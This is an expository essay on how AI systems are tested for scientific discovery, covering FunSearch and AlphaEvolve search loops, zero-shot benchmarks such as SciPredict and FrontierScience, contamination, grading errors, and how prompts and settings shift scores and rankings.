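Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. They usually had it evolve programs that search for a solution, instead of programs that write one down directly. Each search program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best solution so far, so one slow call to the language model can lead to a search through millions of candidates. On one fairly easy problem, a cheap language model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but it beat the published result for a few dollars.

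In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) reported the system's best-known result, a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 scalar multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. The reduction grows when a program splits large matrices into blocks and applies the method at every level. For two 1,024×1,024 matrices, five levels need 48⁵, or about 255 million, multiplications instead of 49⁵, or about 282 million.

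The new method used complex numbers, and the count of 48 leaves out additions and rounding errors. Mathematicians have since worked on all three:

- *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the complex numbers.
- *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) reduced the rounding errors.
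- *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 204 other operations. It works in any number system that allows division by 2, but the paper does not claim that it runs faster on a real computer.

Other groups have built open versions of AlphaEvolve. One, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Engineers have also used AlphaEvolve on practical code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to code for computing on encrypted data.

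### The need for an automatic check

Each of these systems depends on a quick and reliable way to tell a better attempt from a worse one. To check a cap set, the program only has to confirm, for every pair of points in the set, that the third point on their line is missing from the set. A set of 512 points has 130,816 pairs, which a computer can check in well under a second.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues add that the score should measure how much better one attempt is than another. A proof checker is reliable, but it only accepts or rejects a proof, so FunSearch would get little guidance from it. AlphaEvolve also sometimes struggles when small changes to a program do not gradually improve its score. These limits apply to this kind of search, not to all systems. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) recounts that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six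 problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

A score covers only the cases tested. Georgiev and colleagues used one mode of AlphaEvolve to write a program that should work for problems of every size, but they could score it only on some sizes. For one problem, related to the Kakeya conjecture, they gave the resulting construction to another AI system, Deep Think, which proved that it always works. AlphaProof then turned the proof into a form that a computer could check.

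Laboratory experiments are much harder to fit into such a loop because they are slow. Suppose a search needs to score 5,000 candidates. At 100 seconds each, this takes about 139 hours on one processor, or about 7 hours on 20. If a laboratory tests 100 compounds in each round and a round takes two months, the same search takes more than eight years.

Measurements are also noisy, whereas the size of a cap set can be counted exactly. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 equally good compounds and its measurements have a typical error of 10 percentage points. The best result will look about 25 points better than the compound really is. A search system would then put that compound into the next prompt as an example to follow, even though it is no better than the others. Repeating the measurement on the leading compounds reduces this problem but takes more time.

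A simulation can stand in for the experiment. *Materials science in the era of large language models* describes Eureka, a system that wrote reward functions (rules for scoring behaviour) to train simulated robots. Eureka put the best functions back into the prompt with statistics on their performance, and its functions outperformed expert-written ones on a large majority of tasks. Errors in the simulation make its scores less reliable, and a search may find candidates that score well because of those errors.

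*CVEvolve* (2026), which describes a system for processing scientific data, notes that even recent search systems require someone to write a scoring function and collect data for it first. In research, deciding what to measure can be much of the work.

### What to call such a run

A FunSearch run fits neither "zero-shot" nor "few-shot" well. The first prompt contains no useful solution, only a function that treats all points alike. Later prompts resemble 2-shot prompts because they contain two earlier functions, but these are the system's own partial solutions to the problem it is working on, not solved cases supplied by a person.

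Researchers use the term "zero-shot" in different ways. Lyu and colleagues call their method zero-shot although its prompts contain 16 demonstrations, because none of the demonstrations come from the task's data. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Auto-CoT that receives questions in batches of 30. The model answers the first batch without examples, then uses its earlier answers as examples for later batches. From the second batch on, it did about as well as with human-written examples.

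A published result should therefore state what the system started with, how many attempts it made and what feedback it got.

| Run | Starting material | Attempts | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-CoT in batches | unsolved questions | one answer per question | none |
| FunSearch on cap sets | building procedure and a constant function | about a million programs; 4 of 140 runs found 512 points | size of the cap set |
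| FunSearch on packing items into bins | a standard packing rule called best fit | about a million programs; every run beat the standard rules | number of bins used |
| AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems | problem statement, simple program and expert advice | typically thousands of programs | score from the user's program |

Both FunSearch setups count as having "no solved examples", but for bin packing the search started from best fit, already a good solution, while for cap sets it started from a constant function, which gave it almost nothing to improve.

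People also intervene between runs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed a symmetry in one of FunSearch's programs for a related problem, then limited the search to solutions with that symmetry. FunSearch had already raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the limited search raised it to 2.2202. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, observes that many details of an experiment become clear only once results start to arrive. The number of attempts should therefore include earlier runs that led the researchers to change the problem statement or the scoring program.

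Whether the score is fair depends on where the feedback comes from. If a system learned after each attempt whether its answer to a GPQA Diamond question was right, it could score 100% with at most four attempts per question, without knowing any science. A scientist working on an open problem has no such answer key, but a mathematician looking for a larger cap set can check every candidate, so giving FunSearch the same check matches the conditions of real work.

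## Zero-shot tests on recent and unsolved scientific questions

Few scientific questions have an automatic check like the one in FunSearch, so most tests of discovery need questions with known answers that the model has not read. Testers take these questions from recent studies or ask experts to write new ones. They can also use unsolved problems if they can check a proposed solution.

| Source of the questions | Who knows the answers | How an answer could still reach the model |
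|---|---|---|
| Studies published after the model's knowledge cutoff | the researchers and their readers | an earlier preprint or talk, or a web search |
| New questions that experts write for the test | the writers | the published work that the writers drew on |
| Unsolved problems | nobody | none |

### Keeping answers out of training with dates

A model cannot have memorised a result that appeared after its knowledge cutoff, so testers write questions from the results of studies published after the cutoffs of all the models being tested. They also switch off web search so that the models can't find the papers.

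*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from studies published after 31 March 2025. The date a result first became public matters more than its journal date, because many papers appear as preprints months before journal publication. The SciPredict reviewers therefore rejected any task whose paper had a version online by 31 March 2025.

A date filter can miss some leaks, because a researcher may have presented the result at a conference a year earlier or another laboratory may have published something similar. The filter also stops working for models trained on later text. One SciPredict task comes from a paper published in May 2025 and another from October 2025. If a model is trained on text from 2026, its training data may include both papers and the benchmark's public questions and answers. Testers can check for leaks by comparing a model's accuracy on studies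 from before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier studies, it has probably memorized some of them.

Replacing expired questions is expensive. The 405 tasks in SciPredict cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of experts' time, or about $830 and 18 hours per task.

### A SciPredict task from start to finish

About half of the tasks are in biology, and physics and chemistry make up a quarter each. Every task describes an experiment and its measurements but leaves out the results, which the model has to predict.

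In one task, researchers made a small defect in the Achilles tendons of rats. They left some rats untreated and gave the others a gel called GelMA, either plain or with 50 or 100 micrograms of a peptide called GsMTx4. After eight weeks, they examined the tissue under a microscope and gave it a Bonar score, where a higher number means more damage. The model must predict the difference in score between rats given the plain gel and rats given the gel with 100 micrograms of peptide.

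The basic prompt contains only this information, with no solved cases. A second version adds background knowledge from an expert:

- Tendon regeneration depends heavily on the mechanical environment.
- A protein called Piezo1 helps cells respond to mechanical forces.
- GsMTx4 blocks Piezo1.
- The gel is compatible with living tissue and releases its contents slowly.

A model can infer from these facts that the peptide will reach the tendon and change how its cells respond to force. It might guess that this helps healing, but the facts do not indicate by how much. In the study, tendons with the plain gel scored about 9 and those with the peptide about 4. A predicted difference of 4 to 6 points counts as correct, so predicting a 2-point improvement gets no credit.

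Numerical tasks like this one make up 28% of the benchmark. Another 40% are multiple-choice, and the remaining 32% require a written answer, which a judge model compares with an expert's checklist. Changing the judge model did not significantly affect the scores.

### Models and experts on SciPredict

Sehwag and colleagues tested 15 models without demonstrations. The models got 14% to 26% of the tasks right, and human experts got about 20%. The table shows results for six of the models and the experts, first with the basic prompt and then with two kinds of background knowledge.

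| | No background | Background written by experts | Background written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3% | 27.3% | 25.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.0% | 27.3% | 25.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.6% | 26.9% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6% | 22.8% | 19.0% |
| Human experts | 20.2% | 21.0% | not tested |
| o3-mini | 19.8% | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.0% | 22.9% | 20.6% |

Part of each score could come from guessing. Someone who guessed at random on the multiple-choice tasks and got all the others wrong would still score about 10%. Models also did worse on these tasks when the researchers removed the options and asked for the answer in words.

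Gemini 3 Pro beat the experts by about 20 tasks out of 405, which could be due to chance. The experts may also have been at a disadvantage. Sehwag and colleagues write that they matched experts to tasks by speciality, but their list of matched fields includes zoology under quantum and atomic physics. The experts did worst in chemistry, getting 9% of tasks right (9 of 102), compared with 23% in biology and 26% in physics. People who work on exactly the topic of each study might do better.

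### Background knowledge and demonstrations

Background from experts raised every model's score by 1.2 to 5.8 points. The average gain was about 3 points, or about 12 tasks.

The models' own background knowledge was much less reliable. When models wrote down relevant facts before predicting, o3-mini's accuracy fell by nearly 5 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by more than 3. Sehwag and colleagues report that writing these notes lowered accuracy for most models, but at least six of the 15 did better with their own notes than with none. Many of these changes are under 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance for a single model.

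When tested directly, each model got more than 70% of the experts' facts right. Even so, nearly all models did worse when the researchers removed those facts and left only the ones the model had missed. The benefit of supplying facts must therefore come partly from the experts' selection. An expert who picks four facts about tendons has already judged which parts of biology matter for the experiment, and the models often did poorly at identifying these.

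Some of the selected facts may also have come from the study itself, since Sehwag and colleagues allowed experts to use the source paper. One task about a beam of cold atoms includes a statement about how well that type of apparatus performs. The statement does not answer the question, which is about the effect of stronger laser light, but a researcher planning the experiment might not have known it. The 3-point gain may therefore be somewhat too high.

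A prompt with background knowledge is still zero-shot, because none of the four facts about tendons is a solved example. A demonstration would describe another experiment, such as a different peptide in the same gel, and give the measured difference in Bonar score. This would show the model how large such differences usually are, which the facts do not. In Nguyen and colleagues' terms, background knowledge works like a task description.

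### Knowing which predictions to trust

A model that is right 20% of the time could still be useful if users could tell which of its answers were likely to be right. Sehwag and colleagues asked models and experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on tasks they rated 1 and about 80% of the time on tasks they rated 5. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

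Most models were also overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its confidence at 4.7 out of 5 on average and got 17% of the tasks right, while the experts averaged 3.0 and got 20%.

The experts answered 82 tasks correctly in all, so the group they gave the top rating, where their accuracy was 80%, can contain at most about 100 of the 405 tasks. One task they considered feasible concerned collisions between gold nuclei at the STAR detector. The expert had a solved case to draw on, because published results from an earlier run of the same experiment gave a ratio of about 0.4. The expert therefore predicted 0.4, which was within the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40.

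The models also did better on the tasks that experts rated as feasible, so experts could use their ratings to decide when to ask a model for a prediction. That would save little work, because experts are already right about 80% of the time on the tasks they rate most feasible.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may judge their own predictions better, though Busch and colleagues found only a modest link between stated uncertainty and actual error in models from 2026.

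### Questions written for the test

Experts can also write new questions, as they did for FrontierScience, the OpenAI benchmark that uses ten-point scoring guides. Wang and colleagues divided it into two parts, Olympiad and Research. A group of 42 former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads wrote short-answer problems for the Olympiad part, and 45 scientists wrote Research problems that should each take a doctoral researcher at least three to five hours.

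The problems are self-contained, and their instructions partly replace demonstrations. One chemistry problem gives clues about five unknown compounds, for example that the first has a molar mass of 96.08 grams per mole and can be made from five-carbon sugars. It ends by specifying the answer format, a list of the five labels with a structure after each.

The highest scores in the paper are from about a year ago, and the models had no web access:

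| Model | Olympiad | Research |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | below 25% |
| GPT-5 | below 77% | 25% |

More reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score from 67.5% to 77.1% on the Olympiad part and from 18% to 25% on the Research part. Each Research score is an average of 30 runs, but because that part has only 60 problems, a score of 25% still has a standard error of nearly 6 points.

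The writers discarded or changed problems that OpenAI's internal models could solve. This makes the set harder than a random sample of research problems, and probably hardest for OpenAI's models. Wang and colleagues did not test people on it, so there is no human score for comparison. They published 160 problems and kept the others private. If a model later does much better on the public problems than on the private ones, it has probably seen the public ones in training.

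A new question can still be about known science. One Research problem asks a model to explain the method that lets chemists modify certain nitrogen atoms in nickel phthalocyanines, a group of dyes. The scoring guide awards a point for describing the role of thiolate, a sulphur compound. The method already exists, so the problem tests whether a model can explain it, which is easier than inventing it.

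CritPt, a physics benchmark, also uses unpublished research questions. According to Wang and colleagues, it relies on intermediate results that testers can verify, while FrontierScience gives up some of that precision to include more open-ended problems.

### Answering questions and carrying out a project

The Scientific Discovery Evaluation, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, compares the two directly. It starts from research projects that interested its developers and divides each one into recurring tasks, such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectrum. It has 1,125 questions covering 43 such tasks. Standard prompts tell the model to put its final answer between two tags.

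| Field | Questions | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 200 | 71% | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Chemistry | 276 | 60% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Materials | 486 | 75% | GPT-5 |
| Physics | 163 | 60% | GPT-5 |

GPT-5 scored lower on questions from research projects than on the exam questions in GPQA Diamond, where it got 86%. Its scores on the research questions also varied widely by task. It got 85% on planning a single step backwards from a target molecule to simpler ingredients (retrosynthesis), but 23% on finding structures from nuclear magnetic resonance spectra.

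These questions are closer to real research than those in GPQA, but many are not new. The developers took some from GPQA and generated others from public databases of reactions and molecules. The benchmark therefore does little to keep answers out of training data, which may make some scores too high.

The developers also selected 86 questions that the leading models most often got wrong. Those models scored below 12% on them, while GPT-5 Pro did much better and answered nine that all the others missed. The comparison favours GPT-5 Pro because the developers chose the questions based on the other models' failures. An equally good model that made different mistakes would also look better on these questions.

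For the second level of the test, the models worked on eight projects in a loop much like FunSearch, with a program or simulation to score their proposals. Success on the questions did not reliably predict success in the project:

| Project | Related questions | Result of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Find metal complexes that are easy to polarise | weak | three models found the best of 1.37 million candidates within 100 proposals |
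| Plan a complete synthesis of a molecule | strong | no model beat conventional planning programs |
| Find equations that fit data | strong | models beat PySR, a standard program for this |
| Find the lowest-energy state of a system of magnetic spins | weak | most models failed to beat a simple evolutionary search |

The metal complexes show how feedback can make up for missing knowledge. A hundred random guesses would have had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of including the best candidate. But the simulation supplied the scores, so the models only had to predict which changes would help. Larger molecules tend to be easier to polarise, so rough predictions may have been enough.

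A synthesis tolerates fewer errors because every step has to work. If a model got each step right 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete a five-step route only 44% of the time. The models often proposed invalid molecules or reactions partway through a route. GPT-4o did best on this project, although it is older than the other models and does not reason at length. The prompts included known molecules with their synthesis routes, so this was not a zero-shot test, and even with these examples the models were not competitive.

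The project results come from only four models and one search method per project. The developers conclude that precise knowledge may matter less in discovery than the ability to search well. This conclusion fits the metal complex results better than the synthesis results, where most errors were in the details.

### An unsolved problem in logic

With an unsolved problem, the answer cannot be in the training data. A recent case is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on n variables, each of which can be true or false. Every condition names three variables and requires at least one of them to have a given value. For example:

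(x or y or not z) and (not x or not y or z)

There are eight ways to set x, y and z. The first condition fails only if x and y are false and z is true, and the second fails only if x and y are true and z is false. The other six settings satisfy both.

Trying every setting of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had found better methods, but each extra variable still multiplied the worst-case time by a fixed factor. The exponential time hypothesis was the claim that no algorithm could avoid this exponential worst-case time (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*).

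In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced at almost the same time that their models had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's algorithm takes 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ steps, where o(n) is an exponent that grows more slowly than n. If the exponent were √n, a problem with 10,000 variables would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The algorithm also counts the settings that satisfy all the conditions, which is a harder problem. In the example above, the count is six.

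According to the abstract of Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal research version of Claude discovered the result. The proof is also written in Lean 4, which lets a computer check every step, so grading it required no answer key or judge model. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026), says the paper credits Claude with producing the core algorithm without human intervention.

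Nobody could have put a solved example in the prompt, because no algorithm of this kind was known. But the model may have received other help. The abstract does not describe the prompt's wording, any background material or the number of attempts. "No human intervention" could still mean that a person chose the problem and supplied papers about it.

Anthropic also reports that Claude found a new lower bound while working on the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved at the time. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, prompted Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical decisions to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner prompted it to try again, and over a day and a half it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of programs and checked their ideas against known values. The two sessions used 31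 million output tokens.

Sumner contributed no mathematics, but he chose the problem and decided to continue after the first session failed, so a test limited to one session would have recorded a failure. To turn such attempts into an evaluation, testers would have to choose the problems in advance, fix the number of attempts and the computing for each, and count failures as well as successes. Epoch AI's open mathematics problems already provide a list chosen in advance, with a limit on the output per attempt.

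## What a zero-shot score can and cannot show

The validity of a conclusion drawn from a test score is the degree to which evidence supports it, so the same score can support some conclusions better than others. A zero-shot score of 90% on GPQA Diamond can be good evidence that a model will answer similar exam questions but poor evidence that it will find a better catalyst. A laboratory choosing a model for new research may still rely on such scores, because nearly all models have them and few have a record on unsolved problems.

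### From a score to a claim about research

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, treats such a conclusion as the end of a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply his account to machine learning. They write the general form as:

M ∧ A → I

Here M is the measurement, A the additional assumptions and I the inference. A tester states the intended conclusion, lists the assumptions it needs, gathers evidence for and against each one, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The claim about research needs four links:

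| Link | Conclusion at this point | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | The model answered 90% of these questions correctly | The program reads the answers properly and the key is right |
| Sampling | It would answer about 90% of similar questions correctly | The questions represent their kind |
| Cause | It succeeds because it knows the science and can reason about it | It has not memorised the answers or learned a shortcut |
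| Transfer | It can help with new research | Research needs the same abilities, and users can handle the model's errors |

Kane writes that "a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link," so good evidence for the grading does not make up for missing evidence about transfer.

### Errors in grading

A model can know the answer to a question and still be marked wrong because of how its response is formatted or how the answer is extracted. Format errors pushed three early open models below chance on GPQA Diamond, and an extraction error made zero-shot prompts look worse than worked examples on GSM8K. Such problems could be common, because many benchmarks have strict format requirements. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 21.1% require structured output such as JSON, which can itself be difficult for a model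 to produce. The paper recommends testing the format skill separately and allowing retries.

The answer key can be wrong too. LabIndex, a website about AI benchmarks, reports an Epoch AI estimate that 5% to 10% of GPQA Diamond questions, or 10 to 20 questions, are invalid. If ten questions had no right answer among the options and a perfect model guessed at random on those, it would miss seven or eight of them and score about 96%, the same as GPT-6 Astra. With twenty such questions, it would score about 92%, and a higher score would suggest that the model made the same mistakes as the question writers or had seen the key.

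Scores for open answers depend on a judge model, whose own prompt can change the result. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested five wordings of a judge's prompt on reading-comprehension answers from four models. Depending on the wording, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth.

Even an accurate grade covers only what the grader checks. On the naphthalene question, a model that picks option C because it has the longest name gets the same point as one that looks for polar groups. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) makes the same point about professional work, where a test may check that a figure is correct but not the records behind it. The reasoning is often the useful part for a researcher, and a multiple-choice score gives no direct evidence about it.

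### Questions chosen because they have answers

Freiesleben and Zezulka say a score generalises only if the model is independent of the test questions, the questions are a random sample of their kind, and there are enough of them. The last condition is the easiest to check. For example, at 90% accuracy on 198 questions, the standard error is 2.1 points.

Only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any random sampling, and 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were already at hand. Convenient datasets can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. For example, students sit the AIME without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME problems therefore does not predict how well it will do with larger numbers.

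Questions with known answers are unrepresentative of research because someone chose them for being answerable. GPQA Diamond contains only questions that both expert checkers got right. This makes the key more reliable, but it leaves out questions that rest on a false assumption, lack necessary information or have no answer yet, which researchers often meet. Because the model only has to pick one of four options, its score does not show whether it can recognize such questions.

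Even a careful copy of a benchmark can give lower scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, by following the original procedure. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. The ranking of models may therefore generalise better than their scores.

### Questions the model has met before

A model that scores 90% zero-shot may have reasoned its way to the answers, memorised them, or trained on thousands of similar questions.

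Developers often look for test questions in their training data by searching for shared word sequences. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) describes 32 billion tokens of model-written textbooks, from which the developers removed every book that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark question. Only one book matched GPQA Diamond. But the method finds only verbatim copies. The naphthalene question has 14 words, counting the options but not their letters. If a textbook listed the options in reverse, the longest shared sequence would be nine words, and the search would miss the question.

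*MegaScience* (2025) used a language model to find and remove reworded test questions from four science training sets. Models trained on one set, SCP-116K, then scored 1.3 to 1.9 points lower. Scores fell less for two other sets and mostly rose for the fourth. The developers interpret the drops as a sign that the filter removed contaminated questions. It may also have removed legitimate practice on the same topics, and the smaller changes could be chance.

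People outside the company that trained a model usually cannot search its training data, so they look for signs of memorisation in its answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) hid parts of MMLU questions and had six models fill in the missing text. It flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions as contaminated, with the highest rates in science and mathematics, and concluded that models had memorised most of them.

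That conclusion is probably too strong, because a good guess can be mistaken for memory. A model that sees phenol, aniline and naphthalene can guess that the hidden option is another aromatic compound. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate of partial matches for hidden options, 76.6%, but never reproduced a hidden word exactly. Another test in the same paper gives better evidence, because most models became less accurate as the wording moved away from the original.

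The effect on a score depends on how much a model has memorised. If it remembers a share s of the answers and gets a fraction p of the other questions right, then:

score = s + (1 − s) × p

If a model scores 90% and remembers the answers to half of the questions, it got 80% of the other questions right. If it remembers the answers to three quarters of them, it got 60% of the others right. Models with very different abilities could therefore get the same score.

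Even one copy of a test in the training data may affect a model's results on that test. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added copies of a test set to the training data of small models, with up to 344 million parameters. A single copy lowered a model's prediction error on the test below the estimated minimum for a model that had not memorised it. Contaminated models also lost more accuracy than clean ones when they had to write longer solutions or when testers made their output more random. If this pattern holds for large models, testers could use it to detect contamination without access to the training data.

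### Practice on similar questions

A task can be familiar to a model even when every copy of the test questions has been removed from its training data. For *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), developers had Qwen2.5 models write multiple-choice questions in physics, biology and chemistry at several levels of difficulty, and then had DeepSeek-R1 solve them. They removed any questions that matched GPQA. A model trained on this material may never have seen a GPQA question, but it has been trained on many graduate-style questions with four options.

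Benchmarks now resemble reinforcement learning training because both need precise tasks that a program can grade. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that this makes it easy for models to reach high scores on any task a benchmark can measure.

Such practice is as legitimate as a student's use of past exam papers, and it matters only for some conclusions. A teacher who wants a model to answer exam questions can mostly rely on the score. A laboratory with a new kind of measurement needs to know how the model handles an unfamiliar task, and a score on a heavily practised one is weak evidence of that. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that several descriptions of an ability can fit every question on a test but lead to different predictions about the next case. For example, "reasons well about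 chemistry" and "reasons well about chemistry exam questions" both fit a high GPQA score.

### Low scores and hidden ability

Unclear instructions can make a capable model seem to lack knowledge, as unstated labelling conventions did for Jev. If the answer key gives naphthalene's solubility as −3.6 (log mol/L) and the prompt does not specify the unit, a model that answers "30 milligrams per litre" is correct but scores zero.

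*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats test results as lower bounds on a model's abilities. A success shows that a model can do at least that much, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, a tool or a more natural setting. The bound holds only if the successes are genuine, so contamination can invalidate it.

When every model fails, the reason is also unclear. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a challenge in which 160 models used survey data to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out. On a scale where 0 means no better than predicting the average and 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.03 for a layoff. To conclude that such outcomes are unpredictable, a researcher must show that the models were diverse enough and that the dataset was large enough and included the relevant facts.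 The same applies to SciPredict, where every model got most tasks wrong. Some of its experiments may be impossible to predict from the description in the prompt, however good the model.

### From exam questions to discovery

GPT-5.2 scored 92% on GPQA Diamond, 25% on the Research part of FrontierScience and 20.6% on SciPredict. The benchmarks differ in grading and in how their writers chose questions, so the gap does not show which part of research is hard for the model. But it does show that a score above 90% on one set of expert science questions does not guarantee a high score on another, let alone success in a laboratory.

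Reynolds gives a legal example of a failed transfer. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools looked up documents before answering. An independent test later found hallucinations in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

He also warns that two sound studies may not combine into one argument. Suppose one study finds that a model scores 90% on GPQA Diamond, and another finds that chemists get higher yields when they review the model's suggestions. The first study tested the model alone on exam questions, while the second tested chemists and the model together on reactions. The second would justify using the model even if its GPQA score were 50%. The exam score would become useful evidence if someone compared many models and found that those with higher scores also helped chemists get higher yields.

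Direct evidence from research is a better guide to whether AI can make discoveries than a benchmark score, and mathematics already has such evidence. FunSearch found a larger cap set than any known before, and in October 2026 models from Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis. There is less evidence in fields where experiments are slow. Branda, Ahmed and colleagues wrote in *The next paradigm in bioinformatics* (May 2026) that no published system had both combined biological models, AI agents and automated checks and been shown to work on new cases in biomedicine.

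### Typical and maximum performance

"It can help with research" may mean that the model usually helps a scientist who asks an ordinary question, or that it could help if experts got the most out of it. Psychologists distinguish typical from maximum performance in people's work, and the two are only moderately related. They need different tests of a language model as well:

| | Typical performance | Maximum performance |
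|---|---|---|
| Purpose | predict results in ordinary use | find out what the model could do |
| Prompts | the kind users write, in several wordings | several methods, with and without examples |
| Tools and attempts | what users normally have | whatever might help, within a stated budget |
| Result to report | the average | the best method, labelled as the best of those tried |

OpenAI said it used zero-shot prompts in *simple-evals* to reflect realistic use, which makes them a test of typical performance. Multiple choice is an odd format even for that purpose because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, users rarely ask a model multiple-choice questions.

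Maximum performance matters most for safety, because a tester who underestimates a model may miss a dangerous ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several ways to improve a model's results, such as better prompts, tools like a Python interpreter, choosing the best of several attempts, and groups of models that criticise each other. It cites research in which such methods improved results by as much as using 5 to 20 times more training computation would have.

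Human help can also show what a model could do. Kapoor and colleagues had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent made two errors, and a person had to step in for one, when it forgot where its login details were. An automatic test might have recorded a failure, although the agent could do nearly all of the work. The experiment cost about $1,000, so testers cannot run hundreds like it, and a single success does not show how often the agent would succeed again.

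Several attempts raise the maximum in a way that testers can calculate. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2 of 10 attempts. The obvious estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, but it is biased. Lambert gives the standard correction, where n is the number of attempts made and c the number that succeeded:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

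C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. In this example, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five attempts contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

Pass@k describes a real benefit only if the user can recognise the successful attempt. A mathematician can do this with a proof checker, but a chemist with five different predicted solubilities cannot tell which is right before measuring the solubility. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates what 21 models could achieve if an oracle always chose the best model and the best attempt. It corrects for the luck in picking the maximum of noisy results, but users have no oracle to choose for them. One group behind the paper, Martian, sells software that chooses between models, so it has an interest in showing a large gain from choosing well.

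*Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, runs each model with a set of prompts and reports both its average and its maximum score across them.

### Rankings that depend on the settings

Many readers use a benchmark only to see which model is better. This is a weaker claim than a percentage, but the order can also change with the prompt. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, ran six models on seven benchmarks with five prompting methods. Three of the methods were zero-shot. They were the standard prompt of HELM, a Stanford testing framework, the same instruction in another template, and that template with a request for reasoning. In the other two, a program chose up to three examples, and in one of these it also rewrote the instruction. These are the scores on 446 GPQA questions, each with a margin of four to five points:

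| Model | HELM prompt | Other template | With reasoning | Chosen examples | Chosen examples and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 57.6% | 66.6% | 66.4% | 65.5% | 68.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.0% | 62.1% | 61.4% | 64.1% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.4% | 54.5% | 59.2% | 61.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 41.7% | 52.5% | 49.3% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.4% | 55.8% | 55.8% | 56.3% | 52.7% |
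| Qwen3 4B | 34.3% | 35.2% | 50.0% | 47.8% | 52.2% |

GPT-4o scored 5 points higher than Llama 3.3 with the HELM prompt and 14 points lower with the other template, although both prompts were zero-shot and contained the same instruction. The top two models kept their order throughout. Across all seven benchmarks, asking for reasoning raised the average score from 61.4% to 66.2%, and then adding examples raised it only to 66.3%. For these models, the choice between zero-shot prompts affected scores more than the choice between zero-shot and few-shot.

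Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, found larger changes without using any examples. Twelve open instruction-tuned models answered 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 set-ups, which differed in the order of the options, the prompt format and the method of determining the answer. A program either read the answer from the model's reply or took the option to which the model gave the highest probability. The score of gemma4-31b ranged from 31% to 89%, depending on the set-up. The method of determining the answer had the largest effect, and the order of the options had the smallest.

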